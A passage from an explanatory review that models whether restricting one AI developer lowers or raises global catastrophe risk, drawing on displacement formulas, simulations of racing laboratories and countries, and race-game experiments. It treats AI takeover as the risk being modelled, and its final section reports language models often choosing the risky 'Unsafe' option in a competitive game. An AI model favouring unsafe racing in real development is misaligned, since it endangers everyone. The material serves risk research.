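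The two break-even points differ by a factor of at least 25, but the FAA's assumed 14% is above both, so the uncertainty does not change the conclusion. Newman and his colleagues also suggested that airlines could protect infants without causing any switching by supplying safety seats and putting families next to seats that would otherwise be empty. An AI restriction might similarly be redesigned to reduce *d*, for example by withdrawing only a model's dangerous functions so that most customers have no reason to switch.

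### When hazards do not simply add

Total risk may lie between the sum of the developers' hazards and the largest one. One formula covers the whole range:

*R* = (*h*₁^ρ + *h*₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ),

where *h* is a developer's risk per unit multiplied by its capability, and ρ is at least 1. With hazards of 3 and 5, *R* is 8 at ρ = 1, the summed-hazard total. It is 5.3 at ρ = 3 and approaches 5, the weakest-link total, as ρ grows.

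A small change in one developer's hazard changes *R* in proportion to *h*^(ρ−1). The restriction therefore saves *h*_A^(ρ−1) × *ax* and adds *h*_B^(ρ−1) × *kadx*, up to a factor that both terms share. Setting the two equal gives

break-even *d* = (1/*k*) × (*h*_A/*h*_B)^(ρ−1).

At ρ = 1, the break-even displacement is again 1/*k*. If *k* = 5 and A is three times as capable as B, then *h*_A/*h*_B is 3/5, and at ρ = 3 the break-even displacement is 0.2 × 0.36, or about 7%. The table gives other values for *k* = 5.

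| ρ | A is 3 times as capable as B | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 12% | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 7% | 20% | 80% |
| 5 | 3% | 20% | over 100% |

If B is the more dangerous developer overall, the break-even point falls towards zero as ρ grows, as the weakest-link account implies. But *h* depends on size as well as carelessness. A developer that is five times as careful as its rival and ten times as capable has twice the rival's hazard, so it is the weakest link and a high ρ favours restricting it. Where the table shows more than 100%, even complete displacement would not make a small restriction harmful.

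The formula holds only for small changes. When ρ is above 1 and capability moves from A to B, *h*_A/*h*_B falls, and so does the break-even point. In the example with hazards of 3 and 5 and ρ = 3, a restriction that removes a third of A's capability breaks even at 4.8% rather than 7.2%. Closing A breaks even at 2.2%, since it lowers the total only from 5.3 to 5.

The value of ρ has no direct physical meaning, and nobody has measured it for AI developers. It is best used to check whether a conclusion still holds under a different assumption about how risks combine.

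### A race for a single prize

Under the winner's-risk account, the displacement fraction is 1 if some developer is sure to win, because the rivals gain whatever chance of winning the restricted developer loses. The product *dk* then equals *k*, so the restriction raises risk whenever the rivals are less careful, and only delay or greater care can justify it in that case.

Let the careful developer win with probability *p* and cause a catastrophe with probability *a* if it does. If each rival would cause one with probability *ka*, total risk is

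*a*[*p* + *k*(1 − *p*)].

At *k* = 5, if a restriction lowers *p* from 70% to 50%, total risk rises from 2.2*a* to 3.0*a*. To offset this increase, the restriction must also cut everyone's risk by about 27% (1 − 2.2/3.0), for instance by delaying the finish until researchers know more about safety.

The required cut rises from 13% at *k* = 2 to 33% at *k* = 10, but it never exceeds 40% however careless the rivals are, because they were already contributing most of the risk. The starting point matters more, and a restriction on the clear favourite needs the largest cut. At *k* = 5, a fall from 95% to 75% requires a 40% cut, while a fall from 30% to 10% requires only 17%.

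In this example, the restricted developer cannot make up for a loss of 20 points by being more careful. Even if it became perfectly safe, total risk would be 2.5*a*, above the original 2.2*a*. If its risk stayed the same, the rivals would have to reduce theirs by 32% to offset the loss. In general, a developer that gives up some of its chance of winning to become perfectly safe lowers total risk only if it gives up less than *p*/*k*, which is 14 points here. A safety pledge can thus be worth making even in a race for a single prize, as long as it slows the developer only a little.

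If it is possible that no one will finish, the rivals may gain less than the restricted developer loses, and the first formula applies again. At *k* = 5, a restriction breaks even if the restricted developer loses 20 points and the rivals gain 4.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a leading country and a follower under an intermediate assumption. Either country can cause a catastrophe until one finishes, and the first to finish ends the danger from both, perhaps by intervening to protect the world. Displacement then does harm by adding risk before that point and by changing which country finishes first. Gan stresses that the model assumes this ending and does not derive it.

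### Delay that makes displaced capability safer

Capability that moves to B may take time to arrive. B has to build the systems, and by then researchers may have found better ways to control them. If the delay multiplies the risk of the displaced capability by *m*, B adds *mkadx*, and the break-even displacement becomes

1/(*km*).

At *k* = 5, halving the risk (*m* = 0.5) raises the break-even point from 20% to 40%. If *km* is below 1, the displaced capability is safer when it arrives than it would have been at A, so no amount of displacement makes the restriction harmful.

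Gan assumes that a year of safety research multiplies the hazard of every later model by about 0.36. A one-year delay would then raise the break-even point at *k* = 5 to about 56%, but only if B learns as much about safety as A does. Gan assumes that the follower learns at half the leader's rate, which makes *m* about 0.6 and the break-even point 34%. Under the same assumptions, the delay needed to offset the fall from 70% to 50% in the single-prize race ranges from 3.6 months if the rivals learn at the full rate to 6.3 months if they learn at half that rate. These figures ignore any danger from existing systems during the delay.

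The rate of learning is itself a guess. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) fits it to a judgement about how much a 12-month pause would reduce risk. Varying that judgement gives rates from 0.060 to 0.117 a month. Over a year, those rates give values of *m* from 0.49 to 0.25 and, at *k* = 5, break-even points from 41% to 81%.

Delay can also increase risk, because a developer that pauses usually keeps running the model it already has. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares the two effects for one developer. A 12-month pause at the start of a period of rapid progress adds 0.028 of accumulated hazard during the wait and saves 0.201 afterwards. The existing model is more hazardous if the pause begins later, and a pause that begins at month 12.8 or later raises risk overall. Computing power also accumulates during a pause, so progress is faster afterwards.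 If the hazard rises more than in proportion to speed, *m* could exceed 1. At *m* = 1.25 and *k* = 5, the break-even point falls to 16%.

### Diffusion and negative displacement

A restriction on the leader may slow its followers too, because they have less to copy. Let *g* be gross displacement, the share of the restricted capability that B gains through customers, money and staff. Let *f* be the capability that B loses because less knowledge reaches it from A, also as a share of what A gave up. Then

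*d* = *g* − *f*.

If *f* is larger than *g*, displacement is negative and the restriction lowers risk at both developers, so a high *k* strengthens the case for restricting A. When *g* = 0.4 and *k* = 5, a restriction with no diffusion (*f* = 0) is harmful because *dk* is 2. If *f* is 0.5 instead, *dk* is −0.5, and total risk falls by 1.5 times the amount removed at A.

Gan's model suggests how large *f* might be. The follower's speed there is

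own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability),

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, about 10.6% in the main version. Suppose a restriction keeps the leader one unit below the path it would have followed. If the follower's own research stays the same, the follower loses about 0.1 units in the first month. It then loses a little less each month, because the restriction has lowered its own path as well. After *t* months, the total loss is

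*f* = 1 − exp(−δ*t*),

which comes to 47% after six months and 72% after a year. At *k* = 5, B would therefore have to gain 67% of the restricted capability in other ways before a six-month restriction became harmful.

That result depends on a value of δ that nobody has measured. Gan chose it to match two assumptions from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the follower is six months behind and that it would take about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. In a simpler version with constant speeds and the same one-year catch-up time, *f* after six months is 35% if the follower is eight months behind and 76% if it is four months behind. A closer follower that still needs a year to catch up must have depended more on the leader for its initial pace, which implies more diffusion.

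The correction applies only if A is ahead of B and B learns mainly from A. Restricting a developer in the middle of the field leaves B free to keep copying the leader, so *f* is close to zero. Restricting several leaders at once has a larger effect because B cannot simply turn to another source.

Rivals may also slow down because there is less pressure to hurry. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, one laboratory adopts on its own the slower pace that a common rule would set for all of them. Its rivals slow down too, but not all the way to that pace. This slowdown reduces *d*, just as a loss of diffusion does.

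### A weak rule that makes another actor less careful

So far *k* has been a fixed number, but a restriction can change how careful other actors are. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how a safety rule for one company can make another company's work less safe. The two companies are supply-chain partners rather than rivals. A generalist builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The specialist's customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

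In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety. The generalist moves first and pays the square of the safety it provides. The specialist then adds more safety and pays the square of the amount it adds. The regulator may set a minimum safety level for either company. The table shows the results if the companies split the revenue equally.

| | No rule | Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist's product | Minimums of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist |
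|---|---|---|---|
| Safety provided by the generalist | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Safety added by the specialist | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Generalist's profit | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.250 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.188 | 0.005 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the generalist has to provide some safety itself, because if it provided none, the specialist would still add only 0.25 and both would earn less revenue. With the rule, the generalist can save money by providing none and leaving it all to the specialist. The specialist must either reach 0.49 or leave the market, and staying is still barely profitable. The product ends up slightly less safe than without the rule, and the specialist loses nearly all of its profit.

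The loss of safety can be larger than in this example. If the revenue is split equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers final safety, and a minimum of 0.38 lowers it by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues find that this range widens when the generalist takes a larger share of the revenue.

They prove that some weak rule of this kind backfires whenever three conditions hold:

- The rule binds only the specialist.
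- The minimum is below the level of safety that the two would have reached without it. A higher minimum cannot backfire in this sense, since any product still on the market has to meet it.
- Both companies receive some of the revenue, so that both would have worked on safety without a rule.

The proof also assumes that costs rise with the square of effort, though Laufer and colleagues expect the result to hold for similar cost functions. Strict penalties matter too, because the generalist relies on the specialist to comply.

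Setting minimums for both companies can remove the problem. In the last column of the table, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Both would have liked to promise each other more effort, but without a rule, the specialist would have had a reason to break its promise once the generalist had done its part.

This model shows that a regulator cannot measure *k* before a restriction and assume that it will stay the same. For example, if the generalist also sold its model to users outside the rule, those users would get a model with no safety work, whereas before the restriction it had some. Because the model describes partners, it does not show that a restriction on Anthropic would make a competitor careless. OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals could raise *k* in a different way, while Amodei's "race to the top" would lower it.

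Even small changes in *k* matter, because they apply to everything B builds and not just to the capability that moved. Let B already have *Q* times as much capability as A gives up. If the restriction changes *k* to *k*′, the break-even displacement is

[1 − (*k*′ − *k*)*Q*]/*k*′.

At *k* = 5 and *Q* = 10, a 1% rise in B's risk per unit halves the break-even point to about 10%, and a 1% fall raises it to 30%. A 2% rise makes the restriction useless even if no capability moves.

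### The most sensitive inputs

Some of these quantities matter much more than others. For a restriction with *k* = 5, *m* = 0.8, gross displacement of 50%, a diffusion loss of 30% and *Q* = 10, net displacement is 20%, and total risk falls by 20% of the amount removed at A. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time by a tenth of its value.

| Change | Effect on total risk, as a share of the risk removed at A |
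|---|---|
| None | −20% |
| *k* was 10% higher all along | −12% |
| *m* is 10% higher | −12% |
| Diffusion loss is 10% lower | −8% |
| Gross displacement is 10% higher | 0 |
| The restriction makes B 10% more dangerous per unit | +488% |

How B changes its own precautions has the largest effect on the result, although this effect shrinks as *Q* does. If B has only as much capability as A gives up, a 10% rise in B's risk per unit changes the result to +38%. B would presumably also respond less to a small restriction than to a large one.

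Net displacement is gross displacement minus the diffusion loss, and both are uncertain. If gross displacement is 10% higher and the diffusion loss 10% lower, net displacement rises from 20% to 28%, and the restriction becomes harmful. Researchers are more likely to underestimate gross displacement than overestimate it if capability moves to places that nobody monitors. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, a conceptual paper without a formal model, warns that regulation can push risk towards actors who are less visible and less closely monitored by authorities.

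A 10% error in *k* makes little difference, but estimates of *k* could easily be wrong by a factor of two. At *k* = 10, the same restriction would raise total risk by 60% of the amount removed. The choice of combining rule can also reverse the result. If A is three times as capable as B and ρ is 3 instead of 1, the break-even displacement for a small restriction of this kind falls from 25% to 9%, well below the 20% that moves.

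## Calibrated simulations of one-sided restraint

The break-even formula needs values for displacement and for the gap in safety, and nobody has measured either. Gan's two working papers of November 2026 instead simulate what rivals do under stated assumptions about computing power, safety research and competition. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* simulates three laboratories in one country, and total risk falls when one of them holds back. *Agreements Have a Clock* simulates a leading country and a follower. If the leader holds back, total risk may fall by more than half or rise almost to certainty, depending on when it slows down.

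### The shared model

Both papers begin when AI can fully automate software engineering and end when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan calls this stretch the takeoff period and measures capability on an index that runs from 0 to 1. Four quantities change along the way:

- **Compute** (chips, data centres and electricity) doubles every six months, whatever the developers decide. At full speed, a developer spends 50% of it on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers.
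- **Capability** grows in proportion to the square root of research compute, so four times the compute gives twice the speed. Better models also speed up research, tenfold by the end of the period.
- **Safety knowledge**, *S*, grows by about 0.086 a month at the usual level of safety research. It protects every later model.
- **Hazard** comes from running the current model and from training a stronger one.

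The hazard at any moment is

[*h*(*F*) + *j*(*F*)*F*′] × exp(−*S*),

where *F* is capability and *F*′ is its rate of growth. The term *h* is the danger per month of running a model, and *j* is the danger per unit of capability gained. During a pause only the first term remains, and it shrinks as safety knowledge accumulates.

At full speed, capability takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and only three more to reach the end. Those three months account for three quarters of the danger. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a companion paper, the hazard starts at about 0.5% a month. One month at the final rate would bring a 70% chance of catastrophe.

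The main inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals for American regulation. "For the sake of example", it supposes that there are three leading companies, and that a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. If regulators capped the risk each company may take, as judged by outside assessors, the chance would fall to about 40%.

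Gan uses the 40% figure to work out how productive safety research is, and hence how much risk a month of delay removes. The calculation treats the regulation as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. But the AI Futures Project expected such regulation to also give companies a reason to choose safer designs, monitor their systems and withdraw models that misbehaved. If part of the fall from 75% to 40% comes from these measures, the simulations overstate the value of delay.

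### Why a racing laboratory refuses to wait

In the simulation of laboratories, each of the three chooses a fixed share of its compute to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys all three. If they survive, they compete for a commercial prize worth three times what each laboratory is worth without it. Finishing a year before a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning against that rival by 2.5.

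If a common rule makes every laboratory wait one more month, nobody's chance of winning the prize changes. The only cost is that their profits arrive later, which the paper values at 0.25% a month. Waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the industry's accumulated hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points.

A laboratory that waits alone also loses some of its chance at the prize, which costs it another 2.5% of what it expects to earn. Its total cost is 2.75%. Meanwhile, its delay affects only its own systems, which account for a third of the industry's hazard. A month's delay would therefore have to be worth three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, before a single laboratory accepted it. In general, with *N* laboratories, the bar is

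*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

The gap between 0.25% and 8.3% has a large effect on speed. Racing laboratories spend 50% of their compute on capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule that maximises their joint profits cuts the research share to 0.06%, extends the time to finish to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6%. If the rule may add no more than 12 months, for example because of foreign competition, the lowest achievable risk is 47%.

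The racing speed is an assumption, however. The paper chooses κ so that laboratories spend exactly 50% on research, then calculates how much slower they would go under other rules. The result therefore cannot be evidence that real laboratories race because of the prize.

Rules that require precautions do not remove this incentive. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. If every laboratory in the simulation has to spend 25% of its compute on safety, they raise the share they spend on research from 50% to 75%. Risk still falls, from 75% to about 54%.

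### Adding laboratories

The effect of adding a laboratory depends on whether it brings new danger or takes over part of the existing danger. In the main version of the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the industry's hazard at a given research share stays the same however many laboratories there are, so each of four laboratories accounts for a quarter of it. This is close to the share-weighted account, in which splitting an industry among equally careful developers changes nothing by itself.

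Adding a laboratory changes how they all behave, because each controls less of the total hazard and has one more rival to beat. The threshold for accepting a month's delay is 5.0% with two laboratories, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Research rises from 11% to 50% and then to 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then to 81%.

If each laboratory instead has a fixed hazard, as in the summed-hazard account, adding a laboratory directly increases the danger but doesn't necessarily make the others hurry. By the paper's formula, the bar is about 7.5% with two laboratories, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. It falls after three because each laboratory has a smaller chance of winning the prize, so the prize makes up less of its expected earnings. Research can then slow as more laboratories join, but total risk still rises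 in the cases calculated, from one laboratory to five.

Each new firm in Gan's model brings its own compute, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms. For a restriction that closes a laboratory, Gan's model would apply if the laboratory's chips went unused, and the fixed-pool model would apply if its rivals bought them.

### One laboratory slows down

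Suppose only one of the three laboratories cuts its research to the 0.06% that a common rule would set. The table compares this with milder restraint.

| Research share of the restrained laboratory | Rivals' research share | Risk if one laboratory is restrained | Risk if all three are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

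When one laboratory almost stops, its rivals slow from 50% to 35% and risk falls by 18 percentage points, from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction that the same rule would achieve if it bound all three laboratories, but that rule takes almost six years to run its course. A common rule limited to 12 months of delay would reduce risk by 28 percentage points.

Most of the 18-point reduction in risk comes from the restrained laboratory itself. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, two thirds of the hazard would have remained, and risk would have been about 61%. The rivals' slowdown accounts for the other four points.

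The rivals slow down because each now has almost an even chance of the prize, up from one in three. They have more to lose in a catastrophe, and another month's head start adds proportionally less to what they already expect. Their bar for accepting delay drops from 8.3% to about 7.5%. There is also an opposing effect, since a contest between two equals is more sensitive to a small lead than a contest among three. After a slight slowdown by one laboratory, the others slow down too only if

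Π/*B* > *N*(*N* − 2),

where Π is the prize and *B* is what a laboratory is worth without it. If Π/*B* is smaller, they speed up. With two laboratories, the rival always slows down. With three, the prize must be worth more than 3 times *B*, and with four, more than 8 times.

In the simulation, Π/*B* is exactly 3, so if a laboratory slows down only slightly, its rivals do not respond. They have more reason to slow down if it leaves the race completely. The same payoffs then imply that two remaining rivals slow down as long as the prize is worth more than *B*.

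The restraint could reduce total risk even if rivals sped up. If both went to the 95% maximum, risk would be about 68%, below the original 75%. But at that speed, restraint would raise total risk if the rivals were also much less careful, with each posing more than about 2.2 times the restrained laboratory's hazard at the same research share.

These results leave out the most familiar form of displacement, in which a laboratory that slows down loses customers, investors or researchers to a rival that uses them to build stronger models. This cannot happen in the simulation because each laboratory keeps its own compute and revenue from customers does not affect its decisions. The paper assumes that gross displacement is zero and estimates how competitors change their pace.

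The restrained laboratory would not want to keep its promise either. At the pace of the common rule, another month's delay by everyone would reduce hazard by only 0.25%, far below the 8.3% that a racing laboratory requires. In the simulation, the restrained laboratory keeps its promise by assumption.

### A leading country and its follower

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan treats each country as a single developer. The follower starts six months behind and keeps racing whatever the leader does. Gan also assumes that the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate, so at equal capability its hazard is 1.7 times the leader's after one year and 2.8 times after two, as long as the leader spends its usual share on safety. Both become safer over time, but the leader improves faster.

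At the start, 81% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, meaning what it can copy. Even if it matched the leader's capability on the same date, its own research would advance at only 13% of the leader's full speed.

Like the diffusion rate, the 81% follows from the assumed six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time. Catching up takes longer than the lead because diffusion fades as there is less left to copy. With constant speeds, the catch-up time is

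ln(1 + *u*)/δ,

where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops, and δ is again the monthly share of the gap that diffusion closes. The AI Futures Project put the lead at four to eight months. A catch-up time of 12 months implies that diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress if the lead is four months, 80% if it is six and 58% if it is eight. Uncertainty about the lead therefore carries over directly to diffusion.

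If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader pauses for the first 12 months and moves its research compute into safety, the chance falls to 29%. By the end of the pause, the follower has almost caught up, but the leader then restarts with four times as much compute, pulls ahead and finishes first.

If both countries paused for the same 12 months, the remaining risk would be 27%. The leader pausing alone thus achieves nearly the whole benefit, whereas one laboratory out of three achieved about a quarter. The leading country has far more influence than a single laboratory because its own systems account for 67 of the original 80 percentage points of risk, while each laboratory accounts for only a third of its industry's hazard.

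The leader cannot pause alone for more than 12 months without being overtaken, but a mutual pause can last longer, lowering risk to 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36. But a mutual pause becomes harder to police over time because compute keeps growing. A follower that secretly resumed work after two years could catch up in 5.7 months rather than 12.

Better security would let the leader pause longer on its own. If the leader halved diffusion, for instance by preventing theft and distillation, it could pause for about 15 months and reduce risk to 18%.

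### Early pauses and late limits

Other restrictions on the leader reduce the risk much less, and two of them increase it. The table's middle columns divide the risk by which country causes the first catastrophe, if the danger ends when either country finishes. The last column shows the risk if the danger continues until both have finished.

| Leader's policy | Risk if the first finisher ends the danger | From the leader | From the follower | Risk if both run to completion |
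|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, research compute moved to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
| Full-speed research, 25% of compute for safety | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
| 5% for research, 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| 0.85% for research, 25% for safety | 67% | 4% | 64% | 67% |
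| Cap on the monthly hazard | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Only older models may assist research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |

The last two policies, a hazard cap and a model-age rule, are versions of AI Futures Project proposals. Under the cap, the leader slows down just enough to keep its hazard below a fixed level, about 1.6% a month for each of three companies in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Under the age rule, developers may use an AI model in their research only if it is at least a certain age, 21 months in that paper. The leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 75% to 65% with the cap and to 68% with the age rule, but global risk rises from 80% to 97% with the cap and to 87% with the age rule.

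The difference from the early pause is timing. Neither rule slows the leader much until its models are powerful. By then the follower has reached nearly the same level by copying, but with much less safety knowledge. It keeps working with these dangerous systems until the leader reaches the finish that would make both countries safe, so delaying that finish prolongs the danger. The follower also catches up during an early pause, but only with systems that carry little danger.

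Measured as accumulated hazard rather than probability, the leader's risk falls from 1.39 to 1.05 under the cap, while the follower's rises from about 0.2 to about 2.5. The follower therefore adds six or seven times as much hazard as the leader removes. Under the age rule, it adds nearly three times as much.

In both cases, the follower is no more capable at any given date than it would have been in a full-speed race, because the leader has given it less to copy. The displacement fraction *d*, measured at that date, is therefore zero or negative. Both restrictions would pass a break-even test based on *d* alone, because that test leaves out the extra time the follower spends with dangerous systems.

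Moving slowly throughout has a similar drawback. A leader that spends 0.85% of its compute on research barely stays ahead and finishes in month 47. It poses very little danger itself, but the follower causes a catastrophe in 64% of cases. If the leader spends 5% on research, it finishes sooner and global risk is 41%.

The AI Futures Project reached the opposite view on timing. It argued that slowing down matters most late in the takeoff period, when haste is most dangerous and AI systems can help with safety research. It allowed that more time at lower capability levels might be better if rivals can easily steal or copy the leader's models. Gan's simulation includes such copying but holds the productivity of safety research constant. If stronger AI made that research much faster, a late slowdown would look better than it does in the table. The Project would also let the United States speed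 up again if China were about to take the lead, which the simulated cap does not allow.

If a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the leader does best to begin its pause in month 14.8 rather than at the very start. Risk then falls from 87% to 49%, a smaller reduction than in the shorter takeoff.

### When the danger ends

The result that the late limits backfire depends on Gan's intermediate assumption that both countries add to the danger until one finishes and makes both safe.

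Under a pure winner's-risk account, the follower's systems would be harmless as long as the leader finished first, which it does with both late limits. The cap would then lower risk from 75% to 65%. If one country's finish does not end the danger from the other, as in the summed-hazard account, the cap leaves risk at about 99%. The same policy on the same path therefore lowers risk, leaves it unchanged or raises it from 80% to 97%, depending on what is assumed to happen when one country finishes.

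The early pause also loses most of its value if both countries run to completion. Risk is then 94%, compared with 99% in a full-speed race. In that race, the follower alone has roughly a 96% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the leader can achieve little by making only its own systems safe. The best policy in the table is then the slowest one, which allocates 0.85% of compute to research and has a total risk of 67%. It gives the follower less to copy and more time to learn about safety.

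The assumed safety gap matters most in this case. If the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader, the early pause would leave a risk of 62% rather than 94%. If the follower learned at its slower rate but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47%. The leader could then lower the follower's risk by publishing safety research, which is a smaller sacrifice than falling behind.

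### What the figures rest on

One economist wrote both papers and their companion, and all three use the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and says he checked all the output. He describes the numbers as illustrations of a scenario, not estimates.

The AI Futures Project's 75% estimate is at the high end of published opinion. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5% to 10%, and repeats its main calculation at 25%, the forecasting group Samotsvety's figure. With that figure, the threshold for accepting a month's delay falls from 8.3% to 1.7%, and a common rule reduces risk from 25% to 3.8%. If one laboratory followed that rule and its rivals did not respond, risk would fall to about 18.5%, which is roughly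 31% of the common rule's gain. The limited value of acting alone therefore does not depend on the 75% estimate, although there is much less risk to remove at 25%.

At 25%, removing the prize closes less of the gap between racing and a common rule than at the higher level. The share falls from 91% to 69% if laboratories still ignore the danger their speed creates for others, and from 39% to 20% if they already take it into account. Below about 12%, the model cannot reproduce the assumed racing speed, because laboratories would exceed it even without a prize. The surveyed researchers' median is in that range.

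When the leader's own risk at full speed is 25%, a race between countries carries a 28% risk. A one-sided pause could then reduce the risk by at most 28 percentage points, compared with 51 in the main scenario.

Neither simulation also combines differences in safety with responses from rivals. The laboratories respond to one another but are all equally careful, while the countries differ in safety but the follower never responds to the leader. If a real follower slowed down when the leader did, as the AI Futures Project thinks China might, a late limit could lower global risk after all. If it instead saw the leader's restraint as a chance to win and bought more chips, it could catch up in less than 12 months, and even an early pause would have to be shorter.

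## Experiments with people and language models in race games

Experiments can show how rivals respond to one another, which Gan's simulations only assume. Two 2026 studies had people and language models play a small version of the race that Han and colleagues had modelled. Older experiments on weakest-link games cover the case where one careless player harms everyone.

### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each round also paid a few points, worth 2p each:

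| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth round on it had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company that was further ahead at the end won 100 points, or £2, and tied companies split the prize. But a winner that had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. At a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner that chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback. The loser kept its small round earnings and had no risk of a setback.

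As in the 2013 model, these rules give a trailing player a reason to gamble because it has less to lose. Unsafe always earns 1.4 points more in the current round, which is pure gain for a player that is certain to lose. In a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 60%, a player that is certain to win adds almost 7 percentage points of risk with each extra Unsafe choice and loses about 7 points on average.

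### How often people chose Unsafe

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished the experiment. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people, from the second round onward. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. (One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite order, but the table of averages is clear.)

Fernández Domingos and Han originally planned to compare only the 60% and 90% risk levels, and expected the higher risk to make people more careful. They found almost no difference (−0.03 standard deviations, *p* = 0.84). At 90% risk, people chose Unsafe more than half the time, even though two players who always choose Unsafe can expect 6.8 points each, compared with 59 if they always choose Safe.

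The researchers added the 10% treatment after seeing how people behaved in the other two. Its players differed from the others by about a third of a standard deviation, but the lower risk may not be the only cause, because 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the 60% and 90% treatments. People's general attitude to risk, measured by a separate choice among gambles, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

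### The rival's last move and the player's position

After these planned tests failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe when their rival had just done so. The odds were 2.3 times as high as after the rival chose Safe (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 2.9, calculated from the paper's coefficients). For a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move, this means a 70% chance after an Unsafe one.

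Part of this association may reflect pairs in which both players took risks throughout. The preregistered analysis gives each pair its own baseline. For a player who has just chosen Safe, the odds ratio in that analysis is 1.3 (1.0 to 1.8), compared with 1.8 (1.3 to 2.7) in a similar analysis without pair baselines. The lower figure could be too low, because a pair's baseline also absorbs some of the players' real influence on each other.

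The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect depends on what both players have just done:

| Last moves | Odds of Unsafe for a player one step behind, relative to a level player |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | 1.34 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 1.08 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 0.84 |
| Both Unsafe | 0.81 |

A statistically significant increase appears only after two Safe moves, and it is barely significant (interval 1.00 to 1.80, *p* = 0.048). It is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice (*p* = 0.11). A simpler model with one effect of position for all situations gives an odds ratio of 0.94 (0.82 to 1.07), so trailing players were not clearly less careful overall.

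Trailing might still make people take more risks, even if these data don't show it. Unsafe moves carry a player further, so people who like risk tend to end up ahead. Researchers could separate the effect of trailing from the effect of liking risk by giving a randomly chosen player a head start. Fernández Domingos and Han also point to earlier contest experiments, in which people often took more risks when they had little chance of winning.

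### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play this game against copies of themselves and compared them with the human participants. They tested seven models, several of them small, cheap versions. The table shows how often five of the models chose Unsafe at each maximum risk.

| Player | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
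| People (from round 2) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The three Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, and the two OpenAI models barely responded. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at 10% risk and almost never at 90%. Claude Sonnet 5 was cautious overall, choosing Unsafe in 22% of the first five rounds.

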